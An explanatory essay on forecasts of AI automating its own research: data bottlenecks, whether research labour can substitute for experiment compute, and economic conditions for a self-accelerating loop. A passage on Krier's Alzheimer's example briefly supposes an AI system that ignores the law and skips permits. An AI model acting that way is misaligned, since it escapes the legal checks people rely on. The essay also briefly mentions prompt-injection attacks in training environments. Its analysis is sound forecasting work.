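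Even an AI system that learns efficiently needs some real examples, and Davidson thinks companies could gather them quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience in that job to learn from. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way," and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

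Employers might refuse, because their private data often keeps them ahead of competitors. AI companies now routinely sell to businesses by promising never to train on their data. Davidson suggests that an AI company could offer a firm more than all its expected future profits, perhaps in shares, or could train a private model that works for that firm alone. The private model is the more realistic offer, but it gives up the benefit of pooling data across firms. Suppose the 1,000 people work for 100 firms that all insist on private models. Each model then learns from ten people and gets about three years of experience instead of 300. Three years would be plenty for a model that learned as efficiently as a person, but today's models need far more, so money can solve the problem only if the learning method improves first.

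Davidson thinks data will slow the loop. Early AI researchers will rely on millions of human posts and programs about current techniques, but no such literature will exist for the new techniques they invent. Better training data will also become harder to make once it surpasses what the best human experts can produce. But he argues that each of these handicaps makes every generation harder by roughly the same amount. In the invented sequence of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a 50% delay per generation gives 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, so each pass still takes half as long as the one before. If the handicap instead grew, multiplying the passes by 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 in turn, every pass would take 18 months and the loop would not speed up at all. Davidson expects a constant handicap because every new technique arrives without a literature, which is plausible, but nobody can measure it yet.

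### Know-how inside the laboratory

Reed's answer bears more directly on Clark's forecast. He told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow the loop itself, because AI research depends on skills that people learn by experience and rarely write down. These include designing experiments, exercising research judgment, coordinating dozens of projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and making the chips inside them. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered an AI system's questions, Reed suspects that the recording would take months, the first attempt to learn from it would fail, and problems like these would add several years.

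This claim is stronger than the one in his essay, where he allowed that AI research could be automated. Part of it is irrelevant to Clark's milestone, because a model can train its successor on chips that TSMC has already made. For the rest, an AI company is unusually well placed to get the data it needs. Its own employees have the know-how, and it can record their work and test its models on the real job. Reed treats coding as an exception to his argument partly because Anthropic is its own customer. Examples of the biggest decisions will stay scarce, though, because a company trains only a few frontier models a year, even if it can log thousands of small experiments.

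Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several frontier AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work. One of his projects teaches models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Creating the tasks takes "red teamers", specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses, and the supply of top ones is limited. He warns that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells environments, so he benefits somewhat if they are hard to make, but he accepts that the limit could ease. It would ease a good deal if models could write good environments themselves.

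Davidson concedes in the Forethought essay that data bottlenecks "might significantly delay automating AI R&D". Companies have abundant data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgment. If skills that models learn through reinforcement learning keep failing to transfer to other tasks, developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research. The acceleration he defends begins only after that work is done, once a company's AI systems could make about as much research progress alone as its human researchers could alone. Clark's milestone is somewhere near that point, so Reed and Davidson are closer on the part of the question that affects 2028 than the titles of their essays suggest.

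Events since May have weakened the objection for AI research in particular. Sherburn's October test found that models matched or beat experts' judgment in small experiments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Reed cited in May as holding a version of his view, has also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that for every skill, models need vast numbers of demonstrations from at least hundreds of experts. He compared this to a student needing decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn to polish a Word file. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

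Patel was persuaded largely by AI's results in mathematics. AI systems have solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, though they have not shown that they can ask deep new questions. Patel argues that these strengths matter even more in AI research, because an AI company wants a training recipe that works and cares little about the theory behind it. That is a good reason to expect models to become strong AI researchers without many records of human researchers at work. But mathematics is poor evidence about restaurants or drone design, because a computer cannot check that work the way it can check a proof.

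### An observation that would decide it

The table compares the two men's views at each stage of the process.

| Stage | Reed | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Granted in May; later, slowed by know-how that nobody has recorded | Data may delay it significantly |
| AI systems improving AI inside a data centre | Test scores rise, but the gains do not carry over to other work | Slower than without data problems, probably by less than a factor of two, and still accelerating |
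| Learning the rest of the economy's jobs | Depends on long, costly deployment | Most work in competitive industries within about a year |

Neither of them thinks that current models transfer their skills well, or that companies already hold the records they would need. They disagree about whether a learning method that AI researchers develop on digital tasks would also need only a few examples in work that nobody has digitised. Davidson proposes that researchers test this by developing a method on coding and mathematics, then trying it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, the convoluted computer systems of governments and a few real-world tasks.

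Success on software alone would not satisfy Reed. In a more telling trial, testers would fix the learning method in advance, choose several unrelated jobs with few written records, and give the AI system about as much experience as a human trainee gets. Customers or colleagues would judge the results. If the system kept up with the trainees, Reed's main conclusion would be in serious doubt. If its scores on digital tests rose from one version to the next but customers noticed no improvement, that would be a small-scale example of his Goodhart Singularity. Companies could run such a trial before anyone closed the loop, but outsiders might not hear of it. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode of 18 November, Davidson still thought that data would not stop the loop, and he and his colleague James Tillman discussed the case for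 publishing the data that AI companies hold on these questions.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument Transformer summarises, cite self-driving cars as a real case of slow learning. The cars improve by repeated trial, much as AlphaZero did, but they have taken decades where AlphaZero took hours. Safety and practical limits restrict how quickly a car can complete each round of learning. Sceptics expect a self-improving AI to face the same limits in other physical work.

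Driving is an outdated example of a field where AI is still stuck. By November 2026, Waymo was running a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities, and its own analyses had found that its cars had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

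The freeway incidents fit Reed's argument well. A car can drive safely for millions of miles and still meet an arrangement of cones and police cars that its training did not prepare it for, and its makers find this out on real roads. The precedent is weaker evidence about how long a better learner would take, because Waymo built its system with the data-hungry methods that Davidson expects AI researchers to replace. Mistakes in driving are also unusually dangerous. A company can let an AI system write a thousand bad contracts in a test and throw them away, but it can't let cars make a thousand bad mistakes on a public road. The comparison is most useful for work where mistakes injure people and a regulator has to give permission, which isn't the case for training a language model today.

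### Krier on deployment and human time

Reed wants deployment because it supplies data. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier argues that it also supplies the money. Krier leads policy on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind but gives his views in a personal capacity. Other writers were quoting the essay by 12 May 2026, but only an unsigned profile, *Séb Krier*, dates it to April. If the profile is correct, Krier was not replying to Clark's forecast, which came out in May.

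He expects AI to keep shortening the time it takes to improve models. But frontier training is still very expensive, and although investors have covered the losses so far, eventually customers have to use the models and pay for them. Krier quotes Amodei on the risk of buying too much compute too early. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, expects it to grow tenfold in a year and commits to spending $80 billion on that basis. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $50 billion, the company is $30 billion short.

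This makes the loop depend on the economy outside the data centre, but only weakly at first. Clark's milestone requires only one successor, and investors who already fund frontier models in the hope of future profits may well fund that one too. The constraint would matter more if each later generation cost more than the last and customers were slow to adopt it, and less if AI researchers found ways to train better models for less money, as the loop is supposed to do.

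Krier's other concern is human time. He makes the same point as Amdahl's law, that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain, and he thinks executives of large organisations see this more clearly than researchers do. The part that AI doesn't speed up might be research judgment, creativity or bureaucracy. He admits that people can sometimes get around such obstacles. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies bypassed Western bottlenecks by inventing far cheaper manufacturing processes. But this can be slow too, and the companies needed years of trial, regulatory work and institutional change to reshape the industry.

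Krier also doubts that current systems will move easily from exploiting existing approaches to inventing new ones. He expects researchers and increasingly capable agents to make such breakthroughs together in the coming decade, at least initially. This view conflicts with Clark's forecast only if a successor needs a breakthrough, and Clark thinks most progress comes from scaling and fixing what already works.

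Krier's most detailed example concerns what happens after the models improve. Someone asks an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. That system pays a second to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the copper and steel, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor for the mining equipment. Trillions of dollars might change hands without a human buying anything, so consumers who were slow to buy would not hold back this boom. But the cure would still have to work in human bodies, and the companies involved would need land, permits, grid connections and the approval of people who decide what risks are acceptable. Krier assumes throughout that the AI systems follow instructions. A system that ignored the law would not wait for permits, but it would still need results from trial patients.

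These are strong reasons to expect the economy to change more slowly than the models do, and Krier mostly uses them to argue that. He doubts that the wider economy will grow at an ever-increasing rate this decade, even if models keep improving rapidly. He gave a reason close to Reed's in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors. A lot of local knowledge is not written down, he said, and he does not expect one giant model to guess it all. He concluded that businesses would need software that connects models to their own data, rules and customers. Companies can build that software while the models are improving, so the need for it is another limit on how quickly AI spreads, rather than on how quickly it improves.

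A reader commenting on Krier's newsletter, Technologik, objected that Krier was unfair to people who forecast rapid self-improvement, since Forethought and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written whole reports estimating how strong these frictions are. Krier replied that he disagreed with some of their assumptions and gave bottlenecks more weight, but had no better model to offer. The reader also pointed out that AI could help people make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks long before most businesses had adopted it. Krier agreed that those risks were legitimate and separate from his argument.

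## Estimates of whether more research labour can make up for scarce experiments

A company with all the data it wanted would still have to test its researchers' ideas on chips. Suppose it runs a million AI researchers, has 100,000 chips for experiments, and needs 1,000 of them for a week to test an idea properly. It can test 100 ideas a week, so if the researchers took turns, each would get a test about once every 192 years. The compute objection to an accelerating loop is that better software can multiply the researchers but not the chips, so most of the extra researchers wait.

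A shortage of experiments is a much bigger threat to a loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own development than to Clark's milestone of AI building its own successor. A company that replaced its research staff with equally capable agents could run roughly the same experiments as before and build its next model at about the usual pace. Companies keep buying chips, but economists usually hold the number of chips fixed in these estimates to test whether software improvements alone could sustain the acceleration.

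### What a hundred times more labour would buy

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, and often assume that it stays the same however much of each input a company uses. The resulting formula, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, takes a kind of average of the inputs. The larger input counts for more in this average when σ is above 1, and the smaller one counts for more when σ is below 1. When σ is zero, the average equals the smaller input.

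research input = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour (people plus AI agents), and a is the weight on compute. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use K^a × L^(1−a) instead. In the table, both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and only labour increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
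|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, there is always a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve, but it may be high. With 100 times the labour, the gain is 6-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10-fold at 1. With 100,000 times the labour, the gains are 20-fold and 316-fold. Whether the elasticity is below 1 therefore determines whether a loop can run indefinitely on fixed chips, but matters much less in the loop's first year or two.

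Until 2025, the debate relied on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from the rest of the economy. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reviews them. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, and the research group Epoch AI argued that with a value like this, a software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In Davidson's reconstruction, the argument implies that progress could reach at most about 6 times today's speed. He doesn't believe this, because the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while AI automating AI research would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also cover adding more workers, but not making them smarter or faster. And a factory that makes washing machines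 has no equivalent of learning from a smaller experiment.

Davidson also thinks the ceiling is implausibly low, since it would apply even to trillions of superhuman researchers. His evidence includes a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one. The median answer was six times. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that people in the field would find a ceiling of six odd. Davidson's own range for σ is roughly 0.83 to 1.

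### What four AI companies bought as computing got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the manufacturing figures with an estimate based on data from AI companies. Each of their 27 observations covers one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method reads the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of computing. A company with an elasticity of 1 would then use twice as much compute per researcher, which leaves the split of its budget unchanged. At 0.5 it would use only 41% more, because chips are a poor replacement for people. At 2.58 it would use six times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted

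ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where w is pay and r is the price of computing, with a separate constant for each company. The slope is the elasticity. It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 once they allowed for noise in the data. On that figure researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and the queue for chips is a nuisance that enough clever labour can get around.

Frontier models keep growing, so a test that was close to frontier size in 2018 would be tiny today. The second version of the estimate therefore replaces raw compute, K, with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, x·K/T, where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The fitted equation differs only by an added ln(T) term. The elasticity dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. The model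 doesn't allow negative values, but zero is within one standard error, and zero would mean that extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing.

The reversal comes from price changes. Computing became far cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay. If companies could easily use people in place of experiments, they would have shifted their budgets towards people, but they shifted towards compute, which suggests the two are complements. The same purchases therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether one thinks the companies were buying computing or frontier-sized experiments.

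Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. That favours the second version, as does common sense about how laboratories work. But the second estimate has a problem too, because the data contain no yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, which they acknowledge in a footnote amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments. This also means that training compute appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on whether headcount moved with relative prices once training compute is held constant. That relationship was weak, but the data cover only four fast-growing companies, which had many reasons to hire.

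The one-third figure comes from press reports about a single year at OpenAI. Epoch AI lists the reported sums for 2024 as $3 billion of training compute and $1 billion of research compute. But Epoch AI also estimated that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development that year went to the final training runs of released models. By that count, other research and development used nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But drift in the ratio over the decade could bias both estimates, and outsiders have no record of whether it drifted.

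The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, it fell from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.63, so the true value could easily be below 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, which is fair for the second estimate, which stayed around or below zero. But 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for whether more labour can make up for scarce experiments. At 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research input about 7-fold instead of 35-fold.

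Other inputs involved much guesswork. Reliable pay data exist for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's years as a non-profit. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu imputed wages from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and 11 of the 27 observations cover DeepMind. The data end in 2024, before agents could do much research, so all the labour in them is human.

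Repeating the exercise on newer data would be harder because agents now do part of the labour. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents' share of spending will generally understate their share of the value. An estimate that infers productivity from budgets would therefore understate agents' contribution too.

### When the loop could accelerate on fixed chips

Whitfill and Wu combine the research input, F, with a standard equation for how fast algorithms improve:

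rate of improvement in A = θ·A^φ·F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ a scaling constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. They assume an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher, so that doubling A doubles the number of such systems a company can run on its inference chips. Algorithms then improve explosively, with a growth rate that keeps rising, under these conditions:

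| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

With invented values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and a = 0.5, the left-hand sides come to 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5, so the loop explodes only if labour and compute are substitutes. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, extra researchers can raise F only to its ceiling, and the loop explodes only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion.

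The middle row deserves more attention than it usually gets because Davidson's range ends there. Anson Ho, working with Whitfill, guessed that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending, which puts *a* at about two thirds and cuts the returns to extra labour by a factor of three. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models as 1.89 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research input. A third of that is 0.63, but a self-sustaining loop needs more than 1. Scarce compute could therefore stop the loop from accelerating without imposing a hard ceiling.

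People who model the loop have to choose a value, and their differing choices show that the question is unsettled. Tadepalli reported in October 2026 that estimates still ranged from perfect complements to substitutes. He used 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the economy, but compute in his model means the chips that run AI researchers. He acknowledges that he leaves out the supply of experiments, so a favourable result from his model can't answer the compute objection. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) went to the other extreme and treated better algorithms as a by-product of investment in compute, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 model of the whole loop, lists experiment compute only as a possible bottleneck.

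### Getting more out of each chip

In their condition for complements, Whitfill and Wu assume that software progress increases the number of researchers but not the number of experiments. Forethought disputes this, arguing that an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If both double, so does the research input, whatever the elasticity, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 in every row of the table.

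Companies want to know what will work in the next frontier model, and efficiency gains make frontier models better rather than making their training runs smaller. If a company uses ten times as much compute for its final run as for all its tests, the compute for tests is enough for only a tenth of a full-sized trial, both before and after an efficiency gain.

Davidson has two responses. First, researchers may not need near-frontier experiments if they learn to extrapolate from smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, x would grow. Second, he argues that the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

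This second response is weaker than it was when he wrote it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale. They extrapolated that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, chiefly the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. Progress may therefore have looked steady because companies kept multiplying their training compute, which made old ideas more valuable. If so, the steady progress is weak evidence of how well a company could improve its algorithms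 on a fixed stock of chips.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether small runs can predict results at larger scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so a single small test would have badly understated the transformer's advantage. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the widening gap with transformers of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so a careful researcher can sometimes see from small runs that an idea will get better with scale.

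Results from small training runs sometimes don't hold at larger scales. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data, which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected in 2022. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used to derive the original rule. The two rules gave similar results within the range that Kaplan's team had tested and diverged only beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. They also found that gains measured in separate tests don't multiply. A set of improvements that should have made training 21.7 times more efficient made it 7.9 times more efficient in combination. This gap illustrates Lambert's worry about making many ideas work together.

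Companies with few chips provide rough evidence of how far thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with inventions that show excellent research taste, and notes that a shortage of chips leads such companies to try risky ideas that save a lot of compute. But they are at a disadvantage in testing whether an idea still works at scale, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments in large part because they need to test this.

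The reply with the most direct evidence is that better judgment can make up for scarce experiments. Better judgment in effect raises K in the formula, so it helps even at an elasticity of zero, whereas adding a million copies of a mediocre researcher would not raise the ceiling. If the best model's 2.3-fold advantage in Sherburn's test carried over to a laboratory's real work, the ceiling would rise by the same factor, and later models might raise it further.

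The result may not carry over to a frontier laboratory, because the test's small problems came with fast, clean scores, which such a laboratory often lacks. When Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the human experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores.

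A researcher who could predict an experiment's result wouldn't have to run it. Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the test. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and the error that random noise makes unavoidable. On the present trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Thought can replace compute in this way, but it would come late for Clark's forecast that AI will build its own successor by 2028.

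One argument for a high ceiling on what extra research labour can achieve relies on a thought experiment rather than data. A reader of Davidson's essay imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. The reader expected this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly, and argued that, by symmetry, a company whose staff were ten times faster and uniformly excellent should progress something like ten times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if the returns ran out at exactly the level of today's employees. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version of the objection.

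Cutting and adding labour do not have symmetric effects under the CES formula. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. It is also not much of a coincidence that companies are near the point where more labour starts to help much less, because they choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and would waste money by getting far more of either than they could use. People's answers to the thought experiment mostly reflect what they already believe about the elasticity.

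Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Since then, new evidence on judgment has strengthened his case, while new evidence on past algorithmic progress has weakened it. A several-fold speed-up on fixed chips looks compatible with everything above, unless the elasticity is close to zero and judgment does not improve. A 100,000-fold increase would require considerably more favourable conditions.

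### Experiments on the question itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of old data will not settle whether research labour can make up for scarce experiments, and they propose new experiments. In one, an organisation would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Talented teams tend to attract more chips, so without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of talent from that of hardware. Another experiment would take algorithms that work in small training runs and measure how well they do in larger ones. A third would separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. They concede that a test at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

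To measure how well labour replaces chips, the experiment would have to vary both, testing small and large teams with both small and large compute budgets. Varying compute alone would show only how much chips matter. If extra researchers raised progress by a bigger percentage in the groups with more chips, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute would be below 1. If the percentage was the same at both budgets, the elasticity would be 1, and if it was smaller with more chips, the elasticity would be above 1.

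Studies of published papers are weak evidence on whether more research labour can make up for scarce experiments. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited work, though some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Both studies are observational, and citations don't measure whether a training method became more efficient.

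Parts of the proposed work have now been done. Gundlach and colleagues did part of the second task, at very small scale, by comparing designs at different sizes. Sherburn came close to the first from the opposite direction, by holding the experiment budget fixed and varying how much the researcher thinks. Opus 5.0 did better at each higher setting. In the most deliberate version, it had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. This version used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary maximum setting, for 53% more total cost, but the margin of error, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. On this small-scale evidence, extra labour can substitute for experiments, but it is expensive.

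METR (2026) let agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents had continuous access to four servers of Nvidia's H100 chips. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but on this problem the agents seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas before a lack of experiments. METR thought a more economical set-up would reduce the cost without raising the agents' best speed-up, which was modest.

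A large enough group of agents could also run into a limit that more chips don't remove. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many sequences of experiments at once, but each sequence takes as long as before. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work.

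The tools for the full design are available. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that charges an agent for every training run and evaluation and stops it when its budget runs out, so an experimenter can change the budget and hold everything else constant. Trammell's growing groups would supply the variation in labour. The design would be much cheaper to run with agents than with people, because a company could start the same "researcher" a hundred times with different budgets, whereas a human team that repeats a problem remembers its first attempt.

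## Models of the whole loop

Making up for scarce experiments with extra research labour would address only one step in the loop by which AI builds its successor. Even at a company with all the experiments it wanted, the loop could fade if better models barely helped its researchers or better algorithms barely improved its models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Three economic models from 2026 specify the conditions each step would have to meet for Good to be right, with rough estimates.

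### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, starts from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a company needs to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help people find still better algorithms. Past ideas also affect the search for new ones without any AI involved, either by making the next idea easier to find or by using up the easy ones.

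Progress accelerates by itself when

direct effect of past ideas + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on new algorithms) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. To see why the threshold is 1, suppose efficiency has risen by 10%. The company must then make 10% more improvement each month to keep growing at the same percentage rate, because it is adding to a larger total. Without extra staff or chips, growth speeds up if the higher efficiency raises monthly improvement by more than 10%, and slows if the increase is smaller. In industries from farming to chipmaking, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so AI would have to make up the difference.

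The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Models trained with 1% more compute score about 0.065 points higher, and the paper assumes that 1% more algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it (people and experiment compute) have both roughly tripled each year. That makes the "return to research" 1, which means that when efficiency rises by 1%, research effort has to rise by 1% to keep progress at the same pace.

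The remaining number is how much research effort rises when models gain one index point. Given the other values, it has to be at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The table shows a worked example on each side of the threshold. For simplicity, both examples assume that the direct effect is zero and that doubling research effort doubles the pace of improvement.

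| | 9% per index point | 20% per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of past ideas | 0 | 0 |
| Index points gained from 1% more efficiency | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Extra research effort from 1% more efficiency | 0.59% | 1.3% |
| Total, to compare with 1 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Months for three successive triplings of efficiency, if the first takes 12 | 12, 19, 30 | 12, 9, 6 |

A direct effect of 0.5 with the same return to research would change the totals to 0.79 and 1.15, which are still on opposite sides of 1. If the percentages in the right-hand column stayed constant, efficiency would become infinite in a little over three and a half years. The paper reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. Nobody expects the percentages to stay constant for that long, so it is more useful to ask how far acceleration gets before something weakens the loop.

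### How a shortage weakens the loop

A shortage of labour, experiments or inference compute reduces the effect of capabilities on new algorithms, because it delays the work that better models could do. In the 20% case, any of these shortages would end the acceleration if it cut the gain from an extra index point to 14%, because the total would fall to 0.91.

How much an algorithmic advance improves the models depends on data and training compute. In the same 20% case, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, and acceleration would stop if it raised the index by less than 0.05. Whether data will reduce the gain that far is an open question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument by Anson Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, and one by Beren Millidge that most of it is progress in the data itself.

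Training compute matters because some algorithms are useful only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. A company could then have excellent algorithms but lack the chips to use them. However, as the appendix also points out, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies kept buying chips, and a company with fixed chips would look for different ones. University laboratories already do this to some extent.

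The loop can also speed up only temporarily if AI improves just part of the training process. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only a step that uses half the compute, total efficiency can at most double. Some programs also have little room to improve. One that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as fast. According to the paper, such "growth spurts" should be expected, probably where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a model run faster. During one, a company would have trouble telling it from the start of a lasting acceleration.

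### Where the 9% comes from

The estimate for recent models compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent and which scores 16 points lower. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start, then use Anthropic engineers' own report of a fourfold increase in productivity. Multiplying by 1.09 sixteen times gives about 4, so each point corresponds to a productivity increase of about 9%. An increase of 15% a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

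The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate. The figure also measures help with people's tasks, and people are only one input to research. If labour has a weight of about a third, roughly the share of model development costs that goes to researchers' pay in one estimate, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% a point.

But the average may hide a recent rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity rose by half over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, enough to pass the threshold. The authors think the effect is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

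The 15% figure is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper collects estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all parts of training. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
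|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

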